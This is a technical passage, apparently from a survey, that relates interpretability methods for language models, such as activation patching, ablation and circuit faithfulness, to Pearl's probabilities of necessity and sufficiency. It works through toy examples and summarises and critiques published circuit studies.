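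Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps. First, infer from what happened all the background facts that led to the outcome. Second, change the variable of interest. Third, work out the consequences with the background facts unchanged. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching carries out the second step but lacks the model needed for the other two. Their example is a network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what determined this answer besides the activations the experimenter recorded.

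In a fixed network that always picks the token with the highest logit, the prompt and the weights alone determine the output. The experimenter has both, so does not need to infer any background facts. Rerunning the prompt with one activation changed holds those facts fixed, and the forward pass computes the consequences.

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, draw a distinction that shows why this works. In a structural causal model, every counterfactual has a single probability. A causal Bayesian network specifies only how probable each variable's values are under each setting of its direct causes, so a counterfactual generally has a range of possible probabilities. A neural network's weights make it a structural causal model, but a table of average effects treats it as a causal Bayesian network. To get a single value in a causal Bayesian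 network, they assume that a variable's outcomes under different settings of its causes are independent. Applied to the totals for the 100 prompts, this assumption would make PNS 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is wrong in both cases. Galhotra and Halpern warn that the assumption is inappropriate when some hidden factor affects the outcome under both settings, and here the prompt is such a factor.

Joshi and colleagues are right that an average effect doesn't show that a component was necessary on any given prompt, as cases A and B demonstrate. They are also right that we can't infer anything about other prompts from a result for one, and that an experimenter has to specify what stays fixed. But if they mean that counterfactual evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain for networks, they are too pessimistic about cases where the output is deterministic. They themselves told annotators to place patching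 on the third rung when the result concerns an individual prompt. In many papers, researchers would provide this evidence if they reported on how many prompts the output changed, as well as the average change.

### Sampled text and the random seed

Chatbots usually sample each token at random from the model's probabilities. If a model refuses a request in one run and complies in a second run with a component ablated, the change may be due to the ablation or just to different random numbers. The experimenter therefore has to treat the random numbers as part of the background, like the prompt, and keep them the same in both runs.

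Fixing the seed of the random number generator does this for a given program, but the result can depend on how that program uses the numbers. Suppose that on one prompt the model says "yes" with probability 0.7 with the component and 0.3 without it, and otherwise says "no". The program draws a number u between 0 and 1, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end, and picks the token whose interval contains u. If "yes" always comes first, the model says "yes" when u is below 0.7 with the component and below 0.3 without it. Removing the component therefore changes the answer from "yes" to "no" when u is between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens for 40% of seeds, so PNS is 0.4.

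If the program puts the more probable token first, "yes" comes first with the component and "no" comes first without it. Every u below 0.7 then gives "yes" with the component and "no" without it, so PNS is 0.7. Both programs sample correctly from the same probabilities, and for a single prompt they reproduce cases A and B.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the same point in general terms. Two causal models can agree on the results of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, so anyone who asks a counterfactual question about sampled text has to say how the sampling works. They propose the Gumbel-max trick. For each token w, the sampler adds a random number U_w, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, to the logit ℓ_w, and picks the token with the highest total:

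$$\text{token} = \arg\max_w\,(\ell_w + U_w)$$

This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 1, and their noise values are 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The model outputs "Paris", because its total of 2.3 is higher than 1.9 for "Rome". If an intervention changes the logits to 1 and 2, the same noise gives totals of 1.3 and 2.9, so the model would have output "Rome". With noise values of 2.5 and 0.1, it would have output "Paris" with or without the intervention.

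Often the experimenter has only the text and no record of the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues then sample noise that could have produced the text. At each position, they draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token the model chose, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Feeding that noise into the altered model produces one version of what it would have written. Drawing the noise again may produce a different version, so a text has a distribution of counterfactuals.

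They tested the method on GPT2-XL after editing its weights to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris and generated a counterfactual for each. The edited model would have said Rome in 54.6% of cases and still said Paris in the other 45.4%. With x as the original weights and x′ as the edited ones, the 54.6% is an estimate of PN. The edit also changed text unrelated to the Louvre. For continuations of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, the original and counterfactual typically differed by 10 to 15% in edit distance, a measure of how much of one text must change to produce the other. This was the smallest side effect among the interventions they compared, which included steering and instruction tuning.

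The choice of Gumbel noise is a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues defend it as simple and long used in models of human choice, but accept that there are other natural options. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends the method from a language model's own output to student writing. It uses a language model as a stand-in for the process that produced the text, and the recovered noise controls how closely the new version resembles the original. For student writing, the causal model is itself an approximation, whereas for a language model's own output only the sampling rule is open to choice.

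None of this affects experiments that measure logits or the single most likely token, which includes nearly all the circuit studies described so far.

### Necessity and sufficiency rates in a vision-language model

Huang and Wang's *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026) counts outcomes one example at a time, in models that answer questions about images. The researchers show a model a national flag and ask for the country's capital. The model has to identify the country first, and they want to know whether it uses its representation of the country to find the capital.

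They intervene on the portion of an activation that lies along a chosen set of directions, each associated with a word in the model's vocabulary. One way to choose the directions is to take the difference between the activation for this flag and those for other flags, then add directions one at a time to reconstruct that difference. For Canada, the set includes the directions for "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple".

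For each flag there is a second run in which a plain grey image replaces the flag. Huang and Wang keep only the examples that the model gets right with the flag and wrong with the grey image, then make two tests:

- For necessity, they put the country portion from the grey run into the flag run. The example passes if the answer becomes wrong.
- For sufficiency, they put the country portion from the flag run into the grey run. The example passes if the answer becomes right.

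The necessity rate and the sufficiency rate are the shares of examples that pass each test, and the joint rate is the share that pass both. With 35 directions per country in Qwen3-VL-8B, the sufficiency rate is about 85% but the joint rate is only 15%. So in about 70% of the examples, the country portion is enough to recover the capital in the grey run, but the model still answers correctly when that portion is replaced in the flag run. Huang and Wang suggest that other parts of the network may also support the answer.

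This overlap cannot be calculated from the two separate rates. With a sufficiency rate of 85% and a necessity rate of 20%, for example, the joint rate could be anything from 5% to 20%.

The joint rate resembles PNS but isn't the same, because PNS requires changing the component while keeping everything else as it was. Here the rest of the network comes from the flag run in one test and from the grey run in the other.

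| Rest of the activations | Country portion from the flag run | Country portion from the grey run |
|---|---|---|
| From the flag run | right, by selection | wrong if the example passes for necessity |
| From the grey run | right if the example passes for sufficiency | wrong, by selection |

Each row is a complete experiment of Pearl's kind. In the top row, the answer is always right with the country portion in place, so PN and PNS both equal the necessity rate. In the bottom row, the answer is always wrong without it, so PS and PNS both equal the sufficiency rate. PNS is about 0.85 with the grey image as background and much lower with the flag. The joint rate is the share of examples that respond against both backgrounds. It is stricter than PNS and arguably more useful, because it tests whether the country portion controls the answer regardless of the model's other input.

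With directions for the capital itself instead, the larger sets recovered nearly every answer in the grey run, and almost all the examples that passed the necessity test also passed the sufficiency test. These directions are closer to the output, so fewer paths bypass them.

Huang and Wang repeated the test of the country portion, with 25 directions per country, on nine models from three families. The necessity rate fell with model size in all three families. The sufficiency rate rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek models and fell in the Qwen models. A falling necessity rate could mean that larger models rely less on these directions, or that they have more alternatives when someone replaces the directions. PN can't distinguish these explanations, because it is low whenever something else would have produced the same answer.

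## How the circuit criteria correspond to necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues defined their criteria as differences between average scores, while Pearl defined his probabilities as proportions of cases. But both compare runs in which different parts of a system work normally, so most of the circuit tests closely resemble one of Pearl's quantities. Which quantity a test resembles depends on which parts the experimenter changes and what the rest of the network does meanwhile.

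| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the rest does | Nearest Pearl quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising or ablating one component | that component | runs on the clean prompt | PN of the component |
| Denoising one component | that component, which gets its clean value | runs on the corrupted prompt | PS of the component, with a corrupted background |
| Faithfulness | everything outside the circuit | the circuit runs on whatever still reaches it | PS of the whole circuit, with the background switched off |
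| Removal test | the whole circuit | everything outside it keeps running | PN of the circuit as a set |
| Completeness (2022) | a subset K of the circuit, in two runs | everything outside the circuit is off in one run and on in the other | no single one |
| Minimality (2022) | one member v, after a set K of other members | the remaining members run, and everything outside is off | PN of v against at least one such background |

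The correspondence is only approximate because circuit tests usually average a logit difference over prompts instead of counting the prompts on which a behaviour changes.

### Switching the background off

The gas grill from the first section shows how PS differs from faithfulness. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter. Suppose the gas is on but nobody has pressed the igniter, so there is no flame. Pressing it produces one, so the igniter's PS is 1. PS leaves the background as it is, including the gas. A circuit-only run of the igniter, which tests faithfulness, would switch off the gas, so pressing the igniter would produce no flame.

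The same thing happens in a network whose behaviour needs head X and at least one of heads Y and Z. Ablating X always stops the behaviour and restoring X always brings it back, so PN, PS and PNS are all 1 for X. X is therefore "necessary and sufficient" in Pearl's sense, but {X} alone has a faithfulness of 0 because X can't produce the behaviour without Y or Z.

Chang and Bergen's definition of sufficiency covers cases between these two. A circuit is sufficient if it adds the target behaviour to some minimal subnetwork whose behaviour researchers already understand. That subnetwork can be empty, which makes the criterion close to faithfulness. They object to using the full model as the background because the circuit might then rely on computation elsewhere in the model. But an empty background can't show how circuits build on one another, so they suggest adding other circuits to their bigram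 subnetworks.

A circuit-only run is the same run as one in which the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. The claim that a circuit is sufficient by itself is therefore also a claim that the rest of the model is unnecessary. This makes it easier to see what the 2022 completeness criterion requires. For any subset K of the circuit C, the difference

$$F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)$$

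is the average effect of ablating everything outside C when K is already missing. Completeness requires this effect to be small for every K. It is therefore a long list of claims that the outside components are unnecessary, one for each subset of the circuit, and no single PN or PS can stand in for the list. Even a perfect score on all of them would not show that every PN is 0, because effects on different prompts can cancel out.

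### Pasted values and recomputed values

An experimenter can give a component its clean activation by pasting in a stored value from the clean run or by letting the component compute its value from the inputs that reach it. The results are identical if nothing upstream has changed. In a corrupted run they differ, because the recomputed value is based on corrupted inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising only has to restore a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of points that all the relevant information passes through. This is enough because a pasted value already contains the results of everything upstream. In their toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", denoising has to restore two connections, from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron. Keeping the behaviour while noising everything else requires leaving three connections clean, those two and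 the one from the head to the neuron.

When experimenters test circuits by pasting in values, very different circuits can score perfectly on both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose component A reads the prompt and passes a signal to component B, which produces the answer, while component D does nothing. The table shows what happens to the behaviour when the experimenter pastes values into a proposed circuit, and when they instead paste values into everything outside the circuit and let the circuit recompute.

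| Circuit | Clean values into the circuit, corrupted run | Corrupted values into the circuit, clean run | Corrupted values into the rest, clean run | Clean values into the rest, corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | returns | disappears | disappears | returns |
| {B} | returns | disappears | disappears | returns |
| {A, B} | returns | disappears | remains | stays absent |

All three circuits pass the first two tests, the usual ones for sufficiency and necessity. Only the tests on the rest of the network distinguish {A, B} from the other two. When {A} is tested, for example, corrupting the rest of the network pastes a corrupted value into B, so A's clean signal never reaches the output. In a chain of ten components, all 1,023 non-empty subsets would pass the first two tests, but only the full chain would pass all four. The tests on the rest of the network don't detect surplus parts,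 however, since {A, B, D} passes every test that {A, B} does.

Wang and colleagues use both recomputed and frozen values. In their circuit-only runs, the 26 heads recompute their outputs from a residual stream that the ablations have altered. In path patching, they freeze every other head at its original output and recompute only the MLPs and layer normalisation, so that no other head can pass the change on. Path patching therefore measures a head's direct effect on a chosen target, but not how the other heads would react.

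### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether noising or denoising detects a component depends on how its output combines with those of other components. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs, and in an OR gate it needs only one. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to a sum.

They built all three gates in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, A₁ and A₂. An ablated head outputs 0. Otherwise each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. The receiver adds the two outputs to get x, then applies a function built from ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The last two columns show how the receiver's output changes if we noise A₁ while A₂ is clean, or denoise A₁ while A₂ is corrupted.

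| Gate | Function | Neither head | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Both | Noising A₁ | Denoising A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | +1 |

The AND and OR rows follow the pattern Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which noising finds the inputs of an AND gate and denoising finds those of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues add in their first corollary that both methods find every input of an ADDER gate.

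In Pearl's terms, when the other input is working, an input to an AND gate has a PN of 1 and an input to an OR gate has a PN of 0. The OR input's PS is undefined, because the behaviour never disappears when only one input is missing. ADDER gates are harder to translate, because PN and PS need a yes-or-no outcome. If the behaviour counts as present when the output is at least 2, the ADDER in the table acts as an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5 it acts as an OR gate, and with a threshold of 1.2 only A₂ matters.

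A search that removes edges one after another can do slightly better than these single tests. Under noising, it removes the first edge it tests in an OR gate because the output doesn't change. The second edge then carries the whole signal, so the search keeps it. Which edge it keeps depends on the order of the search. Edge attribution patching (EAP) finds neither edge, because it estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact.

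#### The smallest faithful and complete circuits

The second corollary concerns the smallest sets of edges that meet each criterion, where "complete" means passing the removal test.

- The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates and any one edge from each OR gate.
- The smallest complete circuit contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates and any one edge from each AND gate.

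A circuit needs only one input of an OR gate to produce the gate's full effect, but removing the circuit stops the gate only if the circuit contains all of the gate's inputs. With an AND gate, the circuit needs every input to produce the effect, but removing any one of them is enough to stop the gate.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a circuit of six edges. A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, B₁. A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, B₂. B₁ and B₂ feed an ADDER, C, the only gate connected to the output. According to the corollary, the smallest faithful circuit leaves out one of the two OR edges and the smallest complete circuit leaves out one of the two AND edges, so each has five edges.

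The answer for the removal test is wrong, though the one for faithfulness is correct. Cutting the two edges from B₁ and B₂ to C stops everything upstream from affecting the output, so a circuit with only those two edges passes the removal test. Chen and colleagues assume that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output, but B₁ and B₂ don't. When gates feed other gates, the removal test requires only enough edges to cut every route, whereas faithfulness requires at least one complete working route.

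The 2022 definition of completeness gives a third answer, all six edges. Leaving out an AND or ADDER edge makes the circuit unfaithful. Leaving out an OR edge makes the circuit diverge from the model once the experimenter ablates the other OR edge.

Chen and colleagues also state, without proof, that any circuit is a combination of these three gates. If every input is positive, as in their examples, restoring an input can never lower the output of such a combination, so Pearl's monotonicity assumption would always hold. But the Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right answer, and no combination of these gates can compute the XOR in Hadad and colleagues' example. The corollaries are better seen as rules for circuits in which every part helps.

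#### Combining noising and denoising

Since each method misses one kind of gate, Chen and colleagues combined them. They tested the combination in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the greater-than task, and a task in which a word such as "themselves" must agree with an earlier noun. They adapted the search methods ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, the last of which learns a mask over the edges.

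Removing circuits found by the combined method did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as the corollaries predict. Faithfulness improved clearly only for EAP and stayed about the same for the other two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

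They also checked whether the combined method gives more consistent results. For each setting, they found 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how many more disagreements noising alone produced, on average, than the combined method for circuits of 1,000 edges.

| Search method | Indirect object | Greater-than | Agreement |
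|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

The combined method was more consistent in every case, and the improvement was smallest for EAP, which doesn't choose arbitrarily between OR edges. But two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ by up to 2,000 edges, so the largest improvement in the table is about 5% of the maximum. Chen and colleagues report only the improvements, not the original number of differing edges, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency they removed. For Edge Pruning, they combined the methods by averaging two separately trained masks, which would probably reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

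They identify the gates by labeling an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This rule conflicts with their account of the search methods, in which ACDC and Edge Pruning usually find one edge of an OR gate under noising. Denoising also finds that edge, so the rule labels it ADDER instead of OR. The rule usually mislabels one edge of each AND gate as ADDER too.

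The labels still seem to reflect real structure in the model. In the circuits that ACDC found for the indirect-object task, AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, an Induction Head needs input from both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. But the proportion of each gate type depends heavily on the search method. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning finds mostly ADDER edges, so we can learn little about the model from these proportions.

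### Parts that almost every task needs

A gas grill can't cook without gas, so its gas connection has a PN of 1 for every meal. But nobody would mention the connection to explain why one steak was well done and another rare. Philosophers call such a factor an enabling condition, or background condition. Necessity tests can't distinguish enabling conditions from more specific causes, because removing either stops the effect.

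Biologists have had a related dispute over the phrase "necessary and sufficient". They often apply it to a gene or a group of neurons if removing it stops a behaviour and activating it triggers the behaviour. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued in 2018 that this misuses the logical terms. Activating a few neurons in a living animal shows that they can trigger a behaviour given everything else in that animal, which is closer to PS than to logical sufficiency.

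The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small depends on this kind of background, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested it. Even with all its heads, the model has an average logit difference of −1.1 when every MLP after the first is knocked out. The circuit's faithfulness score therefore means the 26 heads can do most of the task without the other heads, provided the MLPs are working. This test is partway between faithfulness with everything else off and PS with everything else on.

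When Chang and Bergen ablated a bigram subnetwork, the model just repeated a single common word, whereas ablating a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. A model that only repeats one word would fail nearly any test of language, so the bigram subnetwork would count as necessary for nearly every behaviour.

#### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Researchers can deal with enabling conditions by leaving them out of the circuit and saying so. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Their circuit has one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to a plural subject, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores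 of the verb forms.

They measured the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48 in the intact model. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced this difference to 0.76, so they report a necessity of (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. For sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the matching phrase with the other grammatical number, such as "The keys to the cabinet", which changed the difference to −2.29. A complete switch to the other verb would have given −3.48, so the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

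This is sufficiency in the sense of PS, because the rest of the model continues to process the original phrase. Yao and colleagues chose it over faithfulness because it is difficult to define what lies outside a circuit, especially when the "circuit" is a single component. This choice also means that they tested pasted values. The attention head alone has a sufficiency of 68%, so the 18 neurons add only 15 percentage points. The ten early neurons may still be important, since the value pasted into the head already includes their effects.

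Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP layer at the subject's position from the circuit because ablating it is "globally destructive". Ablating it raised the model's loss on the correct verb by 0.82, while ablating the sixth MLP layer at the same position left the loss almost unchanged. They suggest that the first layer may construct the information about grammatical number, which the circuit then carries to the verb. If so, the layer is more than a general enabling condition, and the circuit is only the later part of the mechanism. They don't claim that the circuit is complete, and note that a second head also carries some of the signal.

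The necessary parts also changed during training. After 2,000 steps, the model chose the right verb for both phrases in 99.0% of pairs, and it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. By the end of training, after 143,000 steps, accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8%. It then took about 31 neurons to reach 50% on both, and a different attention head had become the most important. A part can therefore be necessary at one stage of training and matter much less later, while the behaviour hardly changes.

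#### Always-on neurons and the layer-necessity test

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (November 2026) handle enabling conditions more systematically in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They used gradients to find the five most influential neurons in each layer for each of 10 million prompts, then grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts.

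They then tested each group, which they call a community, on new prompts. All three tests set neurons in a chosen set of layers to zero at the prompt's last token and measure the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | everything except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
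| Layer necessity | everything except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The layer-necessity test is needed because some layers hardly matter for some prompts. If a prediction would survive the loss of nearly every neuron in the chosen layers, any community in those layers would look sufficient. Pearl's definition of PS has the same safeguard, since it counts only cases in which the effect is absent without the cause. The layer-necessity test checks that the effect is absent, and the sufficiency test checks whether adding the community brings it back. The always-on neurons are active in both runs, so if a prompt passes the layer-necessity test, those neurons were not enough by themselves to produce the prediction.

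One community has six neurons, in six different layers, that make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. The layer-necessity test, which removed the six along with nearly all the other neurons in those layers, gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone. This could be because some of the other neurons favour different words and the six normally outweigh them.

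These results apply only to the chosen layers. The attention heads and all other MLP layers keep running, so sufficiency here is again closer to PS than to the faithfulness of a whole circuit. Even so, only 10.3% of new prompts had a community that passed all three tests in at least one layer, and 3.3% had one that passed in at least 12 layers at once. Some of these passes are due to chance, because the researchers tried thousands of communities and many sets of layers. In a smaller version of the search, real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, and communities with shuffled members covered 2.9%.

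A community can also be necessary even when no single member is. On 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in the six layers turned off, the "an" community had an average KL divergence of 0.06. Removing any one of its six neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the two most important neurons raised it to 0.65, and also removing a third raised it to 2.20. That third neuron has almost no effect when removed alone, but it easily passes the 2022 minimality test if K contains the other two. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

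## What counts as a component being absent

In Pearl's definitions, x′ is a definite state, such as a patient not having been exposed to a chemical. A transformer head has no such state, because it outputs a vector on every prompt. Similarly, every activation has a value along any given direction, even if that value is 0. The probability of necessity (PN) depends on what the model would have done without the head, so the experimenter first has to choose a vector to replace the head's output.

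### Five replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes total ablation, where the replacement value is independent of the prompt, from partial ablation, where it can depend on the prompt. Of the five common ablation methods below, only counterfactual ablation is partial.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves | What the experimenter learns |
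|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything the component outputs | nothing | whether the model copes when the component adds nothing |
| Mean over reference prompts | whatever varies among those prompts | whatever they have in common | whether the model needs the component to tell those prompts apart |
| Activation from a random prompt | the same as the mean | the same, plus facts about the other prompt | whether the model tolerates another prompt's value |
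| Activation from a matched counterfactual prompt | whatever differs between the two prompts | everything else about this prompt | whether the component carries that one difference |
| Fitted constant | whatever varies among the task's prompts | whatever a constant can usefully supply | the least harm that losing this information could do |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that nothing makes zero a neutral value for most components, though it seems the most natural choice. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as sparse autoencoder features. A mean depends on the prompts used to compute it. When Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, they kept the signal that a name should come next, which an average over ordinary text would mostly lose.

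Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a head's output encodes that the repeated name is in the second position, and the experimenter replaces it with an activation that encodes the first position. This removes the correct information and also adds incorrect information, which may conflict with the outputs of other heads.

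Their own method tries to isolate deletion by fitting the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X),\, M(X))\right]$$

Here M_a(X) is the model's output on prompt X with the component set to a, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far that output is from the intact model's. No other total ablation has a lower expected loss than setting the component to a\*. If replacements are drawn at random, independently of the prompt, the expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and none of those is below the loss from a\*.

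For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the loss from the fitted constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing, since the fitted constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other values do. That follows only if information common to all the prompts doesn't count. A head might supply a signal that the model needs and that is the same on every prompt of the task. Zero ablation deletes that signal, while a fitted constant can preserve it, so some of the extra loss from zero ablation may be due to deletion.

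### Two neurons on a circle

Suppose two neurons together represent the month, with activations a = cos θ and b = sin θ, where θ is 0° for January, 30° for February and so on. The twelve states lie on a circle of radius 1, but their mean is the centre, (0, 0), a state the network never enters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the same geometry to explain when mean ablation fails.

Now take a task for which the month is irrelevant, and let the model's logit difference be

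$$L = 4 - 5\,\text{ReLU}(1 - |a| - |b|)$$

On the circle, |a| + |b| is at least 1, so the ReLU unit outputs 0 and L is 4 in every month. At the centre, the unit outputs 1 and L falls to −1.

| Replacement for the two neurons | State (a, b) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | on the circle | 4 |
| Zero or mean | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Both values from one random month | on the circle | 4 |
| Each value from its own random month | on or off the circle | 3.5 on average |
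| Fitted constant | for example (1, 0), January | 4 |

If the behaviour is a positive logit difference, the pair has a PN of 1 under mean ablation and 0 when the experimenter resamples both neurons together. The second value is the right one for a claim about how the model does this task, because the month does not affect the answer in any state the network enters.

Resampling the neurons separately is less safe. Taking a from April and b from January gives (0, 0) again, and taking a from January and b from April gives (1, 1), outside the circle. Of the 144 possible pairs of months, 36 activate the ReLU unit. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if natural activations fill any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, combining one coordinate from one activation with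 the rest from another will sometimes produce a point outside the shape.

### Rescoring published circuits

By 2024 researchers had published circuits for several tasks, each tested in its own way. Miller and colleagues compared seven such studies and found that no two used the same method. They listed six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
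- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to noise a clean run or denoise a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Miller and colleagues then rescored three of the circuits while varying some of these choices. Wang and colleagues had reported that their 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, still at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, although this version best matches the original hypothesis. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the specified ones. Some combinations of these choices scored below 0%. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

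Another of the circuits recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When all its components were replaced with their means, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With activations from an athlete in a different sport instead, the model and the circuit were both right 0% of the time, because resampling gave the model a wrong answer rather than just removing the right one. The low score doesn't refute the original researchers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

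Nobody knows which circuit is correct in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues also examined a transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had graded search algorithms that used resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. They made none when they all ablated edges and were graded against the resampling circuit.

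Li and Janson found a similar reversal for the hand-made circuit for indirect objects. With fitted constants outside the circuit, the best circuit they could find of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one. With the other replacement values, circuits smaller than the hand-made one had losses 84 to 85% lower. Whether the hand-made circuit appears close to the best for its size therefore depends on the replacement values. Fitted constants may make it look better than it is, since the experimenter trains them to minimise the same loss that the test reports.

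### Sixty-seven heads and four reference values

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* shows how large the effect can be in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Each prompt is a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for compliments and "bar" for complaints, and the model has to label one more sentence. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. In the circuit-only runs, the researchers ablated heads only at the final token, where the model answers.

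The table shows the margin that remained. "Matched" values come from prompts for the same task with the same pair of labels.

| Heads kept | Replacement value for the rest | Margin, rare-word labels | Margin, symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 67 named heads | mean over natural text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | mean over natural text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
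| None | mean over natural text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named heads | matched mean | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 79 named heads | matched resampling | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| None | matched resampling | 0.19 | −0.14 |

The 67 heads preserve none of the margin with natural-text means, while the 79 heads preserve roughly half to three quarters of it with matched values. But the larger set includes 12 heads that the researchers added after further searches, so both the heads and the replacement values differ. The rows in which no heads are kept give a cleaner comparison. Replacing every head's output with natural-text means produces a margin of about 0.8 in favor of the wrong label, whereas matched resampling leaves the margin close to zero. Removing the information alone would bring the margin to zero, so natural-text means must also have some other effect.

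The researchers attribute this to distance, since the natural-text means lie 2.5 times as far from the heads' own outputs as the matched means do. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with the natural-text means shifts the residual stream to values that later layers have never received, and the test can no longer distinguish the named heads from random ones.

The fourth reference value was a mistake, which the researchers describe in an appendix. Their data listed each set of sentences several times in a row with different labels, and they initially took replacement activations from the next prompt in the list. For the symbol labels, the next prompt had the same sentences with another invented pair of labels, so the replacement still contained information about the right answer. The 79 heads scored 0.49 above the intact model with these replacements and 0.28 below it with replacements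 from a properly matched prompt. For meaningful labels, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the replacement inserted evidence for the wrong answer.

### States the network never enters

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that mean ablation is a cautious choice. The unnatural activations it can produce should harm performance much more often than they help, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Mean ablation is not a complete test, though. Strictly, a component is irrelevant only if the model still performs well when the component is set to any value it took during pretraining, and mean ablation checks just one value.

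This defence is reasonable for a circuit-only run, where damage counts against the circuit. In a removal test, including the paper's own, the same damage makes the circuit look more necessary than it is.

Injecting an activation can go wrong in the opposite way. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units whose outputs are added. A positive total means class A, and a total of 0 means class B. The third unit computes

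$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

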